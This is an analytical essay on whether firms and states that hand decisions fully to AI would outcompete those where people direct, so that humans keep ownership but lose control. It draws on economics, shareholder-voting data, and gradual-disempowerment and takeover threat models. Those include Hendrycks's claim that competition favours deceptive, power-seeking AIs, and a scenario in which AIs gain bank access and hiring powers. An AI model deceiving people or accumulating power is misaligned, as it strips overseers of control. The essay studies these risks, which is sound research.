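# Competition between owners who delegate fully to AI and owners who direct: can people keep ownership and lose control?

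## The argument and the terms it uses

Company owners and holders of public office can increasingly let artificial intelligence (AI) decide for them. Some writers on AI risk expect firms and states that do this to outcompete those in which people keep deciding. If they are right, and the law continues to treat people as the owners of companies, land and machines, people as a group could own as much as ever while few of them have any say in how their property is used. The argument draws on the economics of organisations, evolutionary reasoning about competition, and a literature, going back at least to 2014, on how people might gradually lose influence to AI without any machine seizing power.

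In an invented example, Marta and Daniel each own a haulage company worth €10 million, and both license the same AI system to set prices, bid for contracts, buy trucks, arrange loans and hire drivers. Marta reviews its proposals every Thursday with her operations manager. She rejects some, such as proposals to close a loss-making depot in the town where the company started or to carry live animals. The review delays every large bid by a few days, and some bids lapse in that time. Daniel held similar meetings for the first few months but stopped because he almost never changed anything. The system now signs his contracts up to a spending limit, which he has raised each time the system has reached it.

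Suppose Marta's company grows by 4% a year and Daniel's by 7%. After ten years hers is worth about €14.8 million and his about €19.7 million, and each still owns every share of their company. Marta knows why her trucks go where they do, and some go there because she wanted them to. Daniel's company has left his home region, moved into pharmaceutical transport, and sold most of its trucks to lease them back. He learned of each move from the annual accounts. He has no complaint about any of them, but if he had come to prefer a different sort of company, his would have made the same moves, because nobody was asking him.

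People still own all of both companies, which are together worth €34.5 million. A person directs about 43% of that value, down from 100% when Daniel still held his meetings. Most of the drop came on the day he cancelled them. His company's faster growth over ten years accounts for only the last seven points or so. The growth rates are made up, and only evidence can show whether such a difference exists.

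### Owners, officials and two ways of counting

Everyday words such as "control" don't distinguish what Daniel still has from what he has lost, so this section defines its terms. An *owner* is a person with legal title to capital, held directly or through shares and funds. An *official* is a person whom the law or an organisation authorises to take decisions that bind others, such as a minister, a judge or a benefits officer. *Full delegation* means that AI takes the decisions and, in practice, the owner or official neither reviews nor reverses them. Daniel has delegated fully even though he may legally reverse any decision, because he never does. A *directing owner*, such as Marta, still takes, reviews or reverses the decisions that matter.

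The *human share* is the fraction of all capital whose legal owners are people. The *directed share* is the fraction of all capital whose use people direct, counting each holding by how far its owner directs it. Write K for all capital, Kᵢ for the holding of person i, and dᵢ for how far that person directs it, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Then, summing over all people:

human share = Σ Kᵢ / K

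directed share = Σ dᵢKᵢ / K

Direction is roughly the degree to which an outcome would have been different if the owner had wanted something different, so giving Marta a 1 and Daniel a 0 is a simplification. Because dᵢ never exceeds 1, the directed share can't be larger than the human share, but it can fall to zero while the human share stays at 100%.

### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, described positions like Daniel's by distinguishing *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. A superior with formal authority can always overrule her subordinate. They argued that she won't if the subordinate is much better informed and the two of them want roughly the same thing, because her own uninformed choice would probably be worse. For example, company directors who wait for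 the annual report before they get involved usually have to approve it, because they have no time left to investigate. The managers who wrote the report then have real authority, even though the directors hold formal authority.

Their model makes the reasoning exact. A principal (the superior) and an agent (the subordinate) face several possible projects whose payoffs neither of them knows at first. The principal can study the projects, and she then learns all the payoffs with probability E, at a cost g(E) that rises more and more steeply. The agent learns them with probability e. The principal's favourite project brings her B. The agent's favourite brings her αB on average, where α, a number above 0 and no greater than 1, measures how far their interests coincide. If she is informed, she picks her own favourite. If she is not and the agent is, she approves what he proposes. Her expected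 payoff is therefore

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

Differentiating with respect to E gives the marginal benefit of study, B(1 − eα), before subtracting the effort it takes. If the agent finds the answer half the time, and the agent's favourite project brings the owner 60% of what her own would, that benefit is 70% of B. If the agent finds it 99% of the time and the favourite brings her 95%, the benefit falls to about 6% of B. That is too small to justify much effort, so she studies little and approves nearly everything.

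Aghion and Tirole had human subordinates in mind, and these numbers are only illustrations. But if the formula carries over to AI, the more capable and loyal the system is, the less reason its owner has to stay informed, and the more completely real authority passes to the system. Daniel cancelled his meetings for this reason, not out of laziness. Aghion and Tirole also list conditions that shift real authority to subordinates even where the superior keeps the right to decide, including overload, urgent decisions, and several owners who each get only part of the benefit of intervening. A small shareholder in a company that runs at machine speed would face all of these at once.

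Shareholders have long had limited control over their companies, and the directed share was well below the human share even before AI. But in those cases real authority passes to another person, such as a chief executive or a division head, whereas with full delegation to AI it does not pass to a person.

### The four premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. Full delegation earns more. Owners who let AI decide without review get a higher return than owners who direct, and officials who do the same perform better by the measures that determine who keeps office.
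2. Competition moves capital and office to those who earn or perform more.
3. An owner who delegates fully no longer directs what the capital does.
4. Legal ownership stays with people.

Therefore the human share holds or grows while the directed share shrinks. (It can grow only where something other than a person held title before, so "holds" is the usual case.)

The argument doesn't require any AI to disobey, deceive or want anything, or any owner to make a mistake, at least in terms of returns. But people can deny each premise separately, and for quite different reasons.

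Premise 1 depends on whether what Marta does on Thursdays makes her company better or worse. She uses the same AI as Daniel, so evidence that AI beats unaided people doesn't settle which of them does better. Aghion and Tirole argue that delegation can help because a subordinate whom nobody can overrule has more incentive to look for good projects. Software presumably doesn't need that incentive, so the case for delegating fully to AI has to rest on the drawbacks of review, which are delay, salaries and any errors the reviewers introduce. The evidence is in "Whether full delegation earns more".

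A higher return changes who holds the capital only if profits are reinvested, investors move their money to where profits are higher, or other owners copy the most successful ones. These changes must also happen faster than whatever spreads capital back out. "How competition moves capital between owners" examines premise 2, including how fast the shares would move for a given difference in growth.

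Premise 3 is not true by definition, although it looks that way, because an owner who never reviews anything might still get what he wants from a *faithful agent*. A faithful agent is an AI that reliably pursues what its owner wants, including in cases the owner did not foresee. If Daniel's system would have kept the trucks in his home region had he cared about the place, then he was directing it, by the definition of direction above. Whether such an owner is directing is probably the deepest disagreement in the argument. "When an owner directs an outcome" makes the definition precise, and "Whether a faithful AI agent keeps its owner in charge" applies it.

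One objection to premise 4 is that owners who stop directing what they own may eventually lose it. An essay by Beren Millidge argues that capital ownership will not protect people's position. "Whether ownership lasts after direction is gone" discusses this objection. "Public officials and the rules that keep decisions with people" treats public offices separately, because nobody can reinvest an office and the law can reserve a decision for a human being. "Tests that could show whether this is happening" describes what could be measured to test the premises.

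### Who has argued it

Each piece of the argument has appeared in print, usually as part of a broader, more pessimistic argument. In 2014 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that people would find it increasingly hard to control events directly in a world where machines do nearly all productive work, including management and investment. The passage appears in *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, a 2024 AI Impacts page by Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future).

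Competition became prominent in the argument in 2023, when Hendrycks published *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. The paper describes how companies might give up oversight, in a scenario Hendrycks called hypothetical and far from certain. At first people check the AI's output carefully. After months or years in which it needs no correction, the company drops the checks to save money. Instructions then get vaguer. A firm whose AI has produced good advertisements from detailed briefs for a year finds it more efficient to ask for a new campaign without giving details. Open-ended tasks require wider powers, so the AI gets access to bank accounts, control over other AIs, and the right to hire and fire. Companies and countries that resist these changes lose to those that accept them.

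That covers premises 1 and 2 and describes how Daniel's meetings ended. Hendrycks also argues that selection operates among the AIs themselves and favours deceptive, power-seeking ones. The four premises don't depend on that claim. They describe selection among owners, which would continue even if every AI behaved well, so someone who finds his claims about selfish AIs far-fetched still has to answer this argument.

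Also in 2023, Critch and Russell, in *TASRA*, a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, described a "production web" of fully automated companies. The companies closest to full automation negotiate faster and handle more deals, and eventually almost all companies have either automated fully or failed. Unlike Hendrycks's story, this one has automated companies preferring to trade with one another because the deals close sooner. If so, keeping a person in the loop puts a company at a greater disadvantage as more of its competitors remove theirs. At the end, the companies still have board members, who are worried and can't tell whether their own companies are serving people or just appeasing them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) retells the scenario at a slower pace. Each company automates fully without planning to, one department at a time, and none can slow down alone without losing its position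 in the market.

In *What we're doing here*, the opening post of the blog *Planned Obsolescence*, Ajeya Cotra set out to think ahead to a future in which AI makes all the most important decisions. In 2023 she called this future the "obsolescence regime". That same year, in a passage that AI Impacts quotes, she compared people training systems much smarter than themselves to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. He cannot tell from interviews, work trials or references which candidates have his interests at heart. Cotra worries that the boy, who legally owns the company, will choose a bad manager. If premise 3 is right, he would direct the company no more under a good manager than under a bad one.

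Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest statement of the argument so far in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They expect AI to make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and resource allocation, and argue that companies which insist on strict human oversight would then be at a serious disadvantage, and possibly uncompetitive. For this forecast, they cite two business books on the quality of AI decisions but no comparison of closely and loosely supervised firms. They expect geopolitical rivalry to put the same pressure on states, and they describe politicians who formally decide but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the law currently is.

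Kulveit and colleagues use the term *relative disempowerment* for a scenario close to the conclusion of the four premises. People keep substantial wealth and purchasing power in absolute terms but lose relative influence over the economy. Labour's share of income heads towards zero, though people may still receive income from capital, redistribution or a basic income. Growth is strong, and the apparent prosperity may hide the loss of influence. Kulveit and colleagues are vague about who holds title to what. They write that AI systems would command a growing share of resources, and they allow that some systems may effectively own themselves.

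### Directing capital and owning it

The vagueness is common. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects people to hand AIs more and more power voluntarily, even if every AI obeys its user, until AIs control the future and an ever larger share of its real resources. "Control" could mean that AIs own those resources or that they run them for human owners, and the evidence to look for depends on which is meant. If AIs came to own capital, the human share would fall, and share registers and surveys of household wealth could in principle show this. If AIs ran capital for human owners such as Daniel, the same sources would show only that he had done well.

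The same distinction matters for remedies. Kulveit and colleagues discuss several measures, including a restriction on AI ownership of assets. Such a law might do a great deal to prevent AIs from accumulating property, but it would do nothing to prevent the process in the four premises, since it would only make premise 4 a legal requirement.

### The case of ordinary software

AI Impacts raises one short objection to its own version of the argument: people do not generally seem to lose power by owning software far superior to them, even when it makes many "decisions" in carrying out their will. A navigation program chooses routes better than most drivers can, but the driver still chooses the destination. Hardly anyone checks the route or feels controlled by the program.

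This is a good reason not to infer that people have lost control just because software makes most of the decisions. The number of decisions is the wrong measure, because a thousand choices of means can serve a single human choice of ends. But the record so far provides little evidence about full delegation. Kulveit and colleagues point out that by early 2025 people had handed choices to algorithms in areas such as product recommendation, trading and logistics, while individual people guided most economic activity. Daniel's system decides which business to be in and where, which is closer to picking the town. The objection also assumes that the owner has a will for the software to carry out. Daniel had one when he set the system up. Ten years later it is less clear what he wants for the company, or whether the system would act differently if he wanted something else.

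## When an owner directs an outcome

Whether Daniel's system would act differently if he wanted something else is a question with an answer, at least in principle. Take one yes-or-no matter, such as whether his company keeps a depot in his home region. Suppose that he wants the depot open, and estimate the chance that it stays open. Then suppose that he wants it closed, leave the rest of the world as it was, and estimate the chance that it stays open anyway. His direction over the depot is the difference:

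d = P(open | he wants it open) − P(open | he wants it closed)

If the system opens and closes depots on its own forecasts and never asks him, the two chances are equal and d is 0. For Marta, who talks about her depot on Thursdays, they might be 95% and 10%, which would make her d 0.85. Her d is below 1 because a landlord may want the site back, or a lease may cost too much to break. A negative d would mean that the system did the reverse of what its owner wanted, so he influenced it but didn't direct it. Where more than two outcomes are possible, d measures how far the result moves towards the new wish, as a fraction of how far money, law and technology would have let it move. The political scientist Robert Dahl used a similar comparison in *The Concept of Power* (1957), where he wrote that one person has power over another to the extent that he can get the other to do something they wouldn't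 otherwise do.

Leaving the rest of the world as it was still means changing whatever would follow from the new wish, including phone calls, instructions and vetoes. The market, the law, the AI system, other people's wishes and the information that reaches the owner stay fixed. If Daniel had cared about his home region, he might have been furious when he read the accounts and restarted his meetings. But the accounts reached him after the trucks had gone, so his d over that move is still close to 0, though his d over the next one might be higher. The strength of the wish also matters, because an owner who would step in only to stop the sale of the whole company directs that decision and little else.

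So d is defined for one owner and one decision. The directed share needs a single number for each holding, which is the average of d over decisions, weighted by their importance. The section "Tests that could show whether this is happening" covers how to calculate this average with real data.

### Benefit, agreement and unused rights

Daniel collects all of his company's profit, but that doesn't bear on d. A four-year-old with a trust fund also gets the whole benefit of her property, but she doesn't run it. Her trustee decides where the money goes and keeps none of it.

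People more easily mistake agreeing with what a company does for directing it, because an owner who likes what his company does, as Daniel does, has no reason to ask whether it would have done the same if he had wanted something else.

The right to stop something is harder to classify. It adds to d only to the extent that the owner would have used it in time if he had wanted to. By that standard, Daniel's right to reverse any contract currently adds very little. Yet he could restart his meetings next week, and that affects how bad his position is. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone does not amount to permanent disempowerment, since people may keep effective decision rights, the ability to replace whatever makes the decisions, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. In their view, the loss becomes permanent only when people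 have no realistic way to reverse it. The four premises lead to a weaker conclusion, because a low directed share describes who directs outcomes now and leaves open whether people could regain control.

### Levels of direction

An owner can direct a company without making most of its decisions, because she can act at several levels. At each level, she can keep acting after her actions have stopped affecting the outcome.

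| Level | What the owner settles | When it carries no direction |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | What the company is for, such as profit or jobs in one town | The system would do the same under any goal she gave it |
| Setting policy | Standing rules, such as no live animals | The rules forbid only what the system would never have done |
| Choosing between options | Which of several proposals goes ahead | The options are alike in everything she cares about |
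| Vetoing | Whether one proposal goes ahead | The next proposal has the same effect |
| Replacing the decision-maker | Who or what decides from now on | Every available successor would decide the same way |

One high-level decision can replace many lower-level ones. Once Marta has ruled that her trucks carry no live animals, she doesn't need a Thursday meeting to reject each livestock contract. An owner can therefore delegate every lower-level decision without losing control, provided her goals and policies actually constrain those decisions. But general instructions have to be interpreted. If the region's largest customer closes, someone or something must decide what "keep the company rooted in the region" means, and that interpretation may affect the outcome more than the instruction did.

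A veto requires less of the owner, who only has to recognise a proposal she dislikes. But she can't use it to bring anything about. If Marta wants a rail terminal and the system never proposes one, she can reject proposals for years without getting it.

Replacing whoever runs the company requires the least of an owner and can be done from a distance, which is why company law relies on it for shareholders. But it works only if the successor would run the company differently. Marta and Daniel license the same AI system, and if rival systems have learned to run haulage companies in much the same way, switching to one of them would change little besides the supplier.

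Daniel's spending limit looks like policy, but because he raises it whenever the system reaches it, it has never affected what the company does.

### Hard cases

An owner who signs every proposal unread directs none of them, since his signature would be the same whatever he wanted. On 8 October 2026 staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets, published two interpretations of the shareholder voting rules that allow something close to this. Mayer Brown's *New CFIs On Standing Voting Instructions In Retail Voting Programs* (2026) explains that a company may invite small shareholders to give a standing instruction that their shares always follow the board's recommendations, and need not offer any other, such as one to vote against the board. Enrolling is a real choice, but afterwards a shareholder's shares support the board on a merger whether or not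 she would have liked the merger, unless she steps in. The staff also allowed standing instructions to follow a third party's recommendations, but told companies to consider whether shareholders would receive each recommendation free of charge and early enough to override it. If shareholders had no chance to use it, a right to override would add nothing to d.

Suppose Marta's system learns from her first hundred rejections. It stops proposing to close the depot and stops bidding for livestock contracts. By the third year she approves everything, so counting overrides can't distinguish her from Daniel in the months before he cancelled his meetings. But her d is still high, because if she had liked the livestock contracts, the system would be bidding for them today.

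Evidence about human managers is ambiguous in the same way. Broadridge's *ProxyPulse*, a yearly analysis by a company that processes votes on shares held through brokers and banks, covers 22,797 directors who stood for election in the 2025 season. Only 473, or 2%, failed to win a majority. This low failure rate could mean that shareholders have no control over boards, or that boards avoid nominating people whom shareholders would reject. Broadridge thinks that a slight rise in support that year probably came from certain large investors relaxing their voting policies, which suggests that the results depend on investors' own rules as well as on the quality of the directors.

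Anticipation has two weaknesses as a form of direction. The system's picture of Marta may be three years old, in which case it follows what she used to want. It may also have learned what she approves rather than what she wants. If she rejects anything labelled "livestock" but approves "agricultural freight", a system that has learned this pattern would label sheep as agricultural freight, and she would approve every shipment.

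An owner who picks from a menu directs only the differences between the items. Say the system offers Marta expansion into Poland, Slovakia or Hungary. She has a d close to 1 over the country and a d of 0 over whether to expand, if staying at home was never on the list and would not have been whatever she thought. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962) Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz made a similar point against Dahl. People who keep an issue from coming up for decision exercise power too, and a study of the decisions themselves will miss it. What matters for Marta is whether the menu responds to her. If the system included three foreign options because she had been talking about growth abroad, then she directed the menu as well. (Whether its advice gave her that idea in the first place belongs with "Whether a faithful AI agent keeps its owner in charge".)

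The last case is a nurse with €20,000 in an index fund, which buys the shares on a published list instead of choosing among companies. The list determines which companies she owns, the fund company normally votes her shares, and managers run the businesses. She can sell, but then another saver owns her shares and the companies carry on as before, unless so many people sell that companies find it harder to raise money. Her d over what the companies do is almost zero.

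Her case also exposes a problem with adding up d across people. Suppose a company has a million and one equal shareholders who settle everything by majority vote. If the others vote as if by tossing coins, each shareholder has about one chance in 1,250 of casting the deciding vote, and so a d of about 0.0008. The formula for the directed share then gives 0.08%, even though the shareholders decide everything the company does. For capital that many people hold together, the test should therefore be whether the company would have done something else if most of the holders had wanted it to. By this more generous test, the nurse and her fellow savers might direct quite a lot, if their wishes reached the vote.

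### Ownership without direction before AI

Shareholders in large companies mostly did not direct them even a century ago. Adolf Berle, a lawyer, and Gardiner Means, an economist, made the classic case for this in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). They examined who had the practical power to choose the board of directors, and so to replace the decision-makers, at each of the 200 largest American companies outside banking at the start of 1930. In 44% of the companies, holding 58% of the 200 companies' combined wealth, they found no shareholder or group of shareholders with a large enough stake to choose the board. They classed these companies as controlled by their management.

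The mechanism was the proxy, a form that a shareholder signs to let somebody else vote on her behalf. The existing management picked the committee named on the form. Shareholders who couldn't travel to the annual meeting could sign, which helped the management re-elect itself, or do nothing, which didn't stop it. Berle and Means concluded that where enough people each held a small part of a company, managers who owned almost none of it could keep themselves in office indefinitely. They also thought that the character of ownership had changed, because owning a share involves no work like feeding a horse.

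Their finding concerned giant companies. Many owners of smaller businesses still ran them, as Marta does, and even in large listed companies an investor with a big enough stake can direct by vetoing decisions. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 Proxy Season Trends* (2026) gives recent examples. In 2025 shareholders voted down the sale of Core Scientific to CoreWeave. In January 2026 STAAR Surgical failed to win enough votes for its deal with Alcon after Broadwood Partners, an investor for 30 years that held 27.5% of the company, opposed it. Owners lose the ability to direct a company when its shares are widely dispersed. Since 1932 funds have gathered shares back into large blocks, but the people who vote those blocks are usually not the people whose money is in them.

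### Who votes the shares

In 2025, according to Broadridge, individual investors held 29.0% of the shares it tracks and voted 28.0% of those, the lowest rate in nine years. Institutions held the other 71.0% and voted 76.6% of theirs, also a low for the decade. These figures imply that individuals cast about 13% of the votes. The rates count shares, not people, so they don't measure what fraction of individual shareholders voted.

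Individuals may have voted a slightly larger fraction of their shares in the 2026 season. *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026) reports Broadridge's finding that individuals owned 6 billion more shares than the year before and voted 2 billion more. The increase in voted shares equals a third of the added shares, a little above the earlier average, but rounding in the two figures could account for the difference.

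Among institutions, index-fund companies have particular influence. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst estimated in *The Specter of the Giant Three* (2019) that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together cast about a quarter of the votes at companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. That estimate is several years old, and the fund companies have since begun to let savers influence some of those votes. By default, a staff team at Vanguard votes on behalf of its index funds, under a policy described in Vanguard's *2025 investment stewardship annual report*.

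Vanguard's alternative, Investor Choice, lets savers choose a voting policy for their portion of a fund. Vanguard (2026) counted 507,000 participating investors in 2026, up from 82,000 a year earlier. They made up about 2.3% of the nearly 22 million investors it counted as eligible, and their $151 billion was 3.8% of the roughly $4 trillion in eligible assets. Unwillingness doesn't seem to fully explain the low participation, because 57% of investors in Vanguard's own research said they wanted to participate in voting programmes. But choosing a policy requires some reading, unlike answering a survey, and each saver knows that her portion will hardly ever decide a vote.

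Take-up depends a good deal on who is counted. In 2025 Vanguard reported take-up of nearly 10% by assets among clients who held the participating funds directly with the company. The 2026 total could also grow, since Vanguard plans to extend the programme to all its US equity index funds in 2027, and savers have already chosen policies for $120 billion of assets in the funds that will join. Vanguard also reports that nearly 80 retirement plan sponsors take part, representing over a million savers, but a saver whose employer's plan has joined need not have chosen anything.

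Investor Choice is also a real example of the menu case. Savers choose among five policies that Vanguard selected. By value, 38% of the 2026 choices went to following each company's board and 28% to Vanguard's own policy, so roughly two-thirds of the participating money followed boards or Vanguard, who would have had a large say anyway. The other third, some $53 billion, is about 1.3% of what was eligible. Still, savers can express some of what they want through the menu, and their different wishes led to different votes, as direction requires. Among investors under 30, 38% chose a policy that stresses environmental and social issues, compared with 16% of those aged 62 to 80. But no policy lets a saver decide case by case, for example to support a board on pay and oppose it on a merger.

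One option is mirror voting, in which a holding copies the split of all the other votes. Suppose other shareholders vote 60 to 40 for a merger. A mirrored block of any size also splits 60 to 40, so it doesn't change the result. The owner of a mirrored holding has a d of exactly 0 on every proposal, and the shareholders who do vote have a correspondingly higher d. On 2 December the SEC (2026) told investment advisers that they and their clients may agree to vote this way, to pass votes through to the fund's investors, or not to vote at all. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, said it was time to break with a near-unwritten rule of voting every share. Pass-through voting could raise the directed share, if savers use it. Mirror voting and not voting leave the decision to the shareholders who still vote.

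### An AI tool at JPMorgan

In all these arrangements, a person decides how to vote. Reports in January 2026 suggested that one of the world's largest asset managers had begun to change this. *JPMorgan replaces proxy advisers with AI for voting US shares*, a Bloomberg story in The Business Times, reported that JPMorgan Chase's asset-management unit had cut ties with proxy advisers, which advise investors how to vote. The unit would instead use an in-house AI platform, Proxy IQ, to manage votes and analyse data on more than 3,000 annual company meetings.

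It seems well established that JPMorgan replaced its proxy advisers. ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform* draws on a company memo the outlet saw, and The Daily Upside's *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Votes with Its Feet on Proxy Advisors* (2026) quotes JPMorgan's claim in the memo that it was the first major investment firm to stop relying on outside advisers for its US voting.

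The headline overstates the evidence. In Bloomberg's own text, the AI assists with votes. The Daily Upside reports that portfolio managers use the tool's data to guide their votes, and *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape*, a law-firm memorandum (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026), also describes a tool that makes recommendations to them. The software has replaced the advisers, but the portfolio managers still have the vote.

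How much the portfolio managers direct the voting depends on what they do with the recommendations. Three thousand meetings, each with several proposals, leave little time for reading, and a manager who accepts every recommendation is approving votes without reading the proposals. The same could have been true when the recommendations came from an outside firm. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had complained for years of the advisers' "undue influence" on shareholder elections, in effect saying that real authority had moved to them. To judge how much the managers direct, we would need to know how often they depart from Proxy IQ's recommendations and why, but the press accounts don't include this. For the clients whose money it is, the change from adviser to software probably makes no difference to d, which was already close to 0.

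### Direction that passes to no person

In the companies that Berle and Means studied, the owners' d was low but someone else's was high. If a railway's president had wanted a different route, the company might well have built it. Similarly, the wishes of a fund company's voting team today, or of the people who write the team's policy, alter how the company votes its shares. The directed share counts only direction by owners, so both cases count as a loss even though a person still directs the outcome.

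Full delegation to AI is different if the same test shows that nobody had much influence on the outcome. Daniel's trucks would have left the region whatever he, his drivers, his accountant or his bank manager had wanted. When managers run a company against its owners' wishes, the owners can argue with them, sue them, or sell to an investor who will remove them. Each of these works by changing what a person wants or which person decides. An owner in Daniel's position has no such person to persuade or replace, so he has to take the decisions back himself or hand them to somebody else.

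"No person" is too strong. Customers could still keep trucks empty by refusing to buy from livestock hauliers, and a legislature could still ban the trade, but both could do the same to a company with human managers. The developer of the AI system is a more serious exception, because its staff could change what thousands of companies do at once by changing how they train one product. If they used that power to favour particular routes, industries or towns, direction would have passed from many owners to a few people who own none of the trucks. That is closer to what Berle and Means described than to the argument's prediction. The argument assumes that developers build a system to run companies profitably and then leave the choice of business to it. Most developers may well behave that way, but the four premises don't guarantee it.

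## Whether full delegation earns more

Daniel's company avoids the delay, salaries and errors that Marta's review may bring. He might also gain from what economists call commitment, because rivals may treat his company differently if they know that he won't step in.

Commitment is the only advantage of full delegation that requires an owner who can't intervene. An owner can reduce the drawbacks of review by reviewing less, so Marta might earn more than Daniel, and more than she does now, if she met her manager for only an hour a month.

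### What a review has to earn

Salaries are probably the smallest drawback. Suppose Marta and her manager each spend half of every Thursday on the review. Together, they spend a fifth of a full-time job on it. If a senior post costs €100,000 a year, the review costs €20,000, or 0.2% of a €10 million company. Daniel's hypothetical lead of three percentage points is worth about €300,000 in the first year, so nearly all of it would have to come from something other than saved salaries.

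For a single decision, let w be the chance that the AI's proposal is a mistake, h the chance that the reviewer catches a mistake, and L the loss she avoids by catching it. Let f be the chance that she rejects a good proposal, G the profit she loses when she does, and t the cost of her time and the delay. Review then pays if

w·h·L > (1 − w)·f·G + t

Suppose one haulage contract in ten is a mistake that would lose €20,000. Marta reviews every contract, at a cost of €200 each in time and delay. She catches half of the mistakes but wrongly rejects one good contract in twenty, losing €5,000 each time. On average, her review gains €1,000 per contract and costs €425. If a better AI makes a mistake only once in a hundred contracts, the gain falls to €100 while the cost rises slightly to about €450, so she should stop reviewing them. But even at that lower error rate, she should still check proposals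 to close a depot if a mistaken closure would lose €2 million. Catching half of those mistakes gains an average of €10,000 per proposal, which is more than the review costs unless she loses nearly €200,000 or more for each good closure she blocks.

As the AI improves, an owner who cares only about profit should review fewer decisions, but not necessarily none. Full delegation earns more than well-chosen partial review only if review would no longer raise profit on any decision, the owner can't tell in advance which decisions to review, or committing to full delegation earns more than those reviews would.

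But Marta doesn't care only about profit. When she turns down a lucrative livestock contract, she gives up G on purpose. Because some of what she wants reduces her profit, her company may grow more slowly than Daniel's even if she never makes an error of judgement.

### Whether reviewers improve decisions

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, was for a while the standard summary of the evidence. They pooled 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. But it tended to do better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when they were less accurate. In one experiment on classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time,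 the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

Those experiments used AI systems from 2023 or earlier. AI now beats people at many more tasks, so more reviewers are probably in the position of the people reading hotel reviews. But in most of the experiments, a person received an AI's answer and then gave her own, and few tested what happens when the AI decides.

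Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, came closer to comparing Marta with Daniel. They had 243 people bargain in groups of three over coloured chips, which had a different private value for each player. On each of nine turns, one player offered a trade and the other two accepted or declined. Every group played three games in random order, each with a different kind of help from the same AI model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. An adviser recommended moves, which the player could change. A coach commented on moves the player had drafted. A delegate made the move itself, and the player could not change or veto it. Players could also choose to play any turn without the AI.

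In an earlier study, groups without AI captured about 54% of the largest possible gain from trade. Access to the delegate raised this by 8.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the coach and 0.6 for the adviser. But 44% of participants said they would choose the adviser for another game, and only 19% said they would choose the delegate.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter", meaning that people who review good proposals make them more cautious and even-handed, and so earn less. Players who asked the adviser for an offer changed 29% of its suggestions, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Players with a coach kept their first decision to accept or decline 96% of the time, even when the coach advised the opposite.

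The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The delegate's gain would be statistically significant on its own (p = 0.033), but not after correcting for the three kinds of help tested (p = 0.10). Accepted offers made with AI help were worth 3.20 per trade to the two traders in the adviser games and 3.29 in the delegate games, so players' edits can't have reduced their value much. Most of the difference came from offers that players wrote without AI, which were worth 2.68 in the adviser games and 3.11 in the delegate games. Zhu and colleagues think the delegates' offers raised the standard of everyone's trading, but they warn that good bargainers may have chosen to trade without AI in the delegate games. Players had 60 seconds for each offer, and those using an adviser waited about 11 seconds for the AI before they could start reading.

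In the delegate games, players who never used the delegate to make an offer captured 0.218 of the possible surplus on average, and those who used it captured 0.201. Because players chose whether to use the delegate, this difference doesn't prove that delegating hurt them. But premise 1 requires delegating owners to earn more than the owners they compete with, and the players who delegated in this experiment did not earn more than those who didn't.

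People still seem to contribute a good deal to AI's work on longer tasks. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it meant a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that over half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. If the agents would have failed without that help, full delegation would have lost OpenAI most of its successes on tasks of that length. It would also have saved the time researchers spent intervening, which the figure doesn't measure.

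### Businesses run by AI

Experiments in which an AI runs a real business have been small, and none has included a comparison group in which an owner reviews the AI's decisions. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The AI chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, and it lost money. It turned down $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes below cost, and let staff talk it into discounts.

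The shop did better with newer models, and by the end of 2025, in the project's second phase, it had mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic partly credited procedures, such as making the AI check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. A person also stopped at least one illegal deal. The AI was ready to agree a price for a large future delivery of onions until an employee took a few seconds to point out that a little-known US law from 1958 bans trading in onion futures.

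In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic had AI agents buy and sell belongings on behalf of 69 of its employees, who could not step in during the bargaining. The agents closed 186 deals. Employees with a stronger model got better terms, but those with a weaker one didn't notice their disadvantage. If an owner in Daniel's position can't tell from his results whether his system bargains well, he may keep delegating to a poor one and lose money to owners with better software.

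### Speed

An owner gains from speed when an opportunity disappears before a person can look at it. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, tracked allergy medicine prices at the five largest online retailers in that category. Two could change a price within an hour, one changed prices daily, and two changed them weekly. For the same products, the daily retailer charged 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more than the fastest.

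Their explanation is that the slow retailers don't try to be cheapest because they know a fast rival will undercut any price they set. In their model, the fast firm charges less and earns more, and the slow firms also gain because competition is weaker. When Brown and MacKay fitted a version of the model to the five retailers, average prices were 5% higher and profits 10% higher than if all five had set prices simultaneously. They observed the price differences between retailers in the data but estimated the profits using the model.

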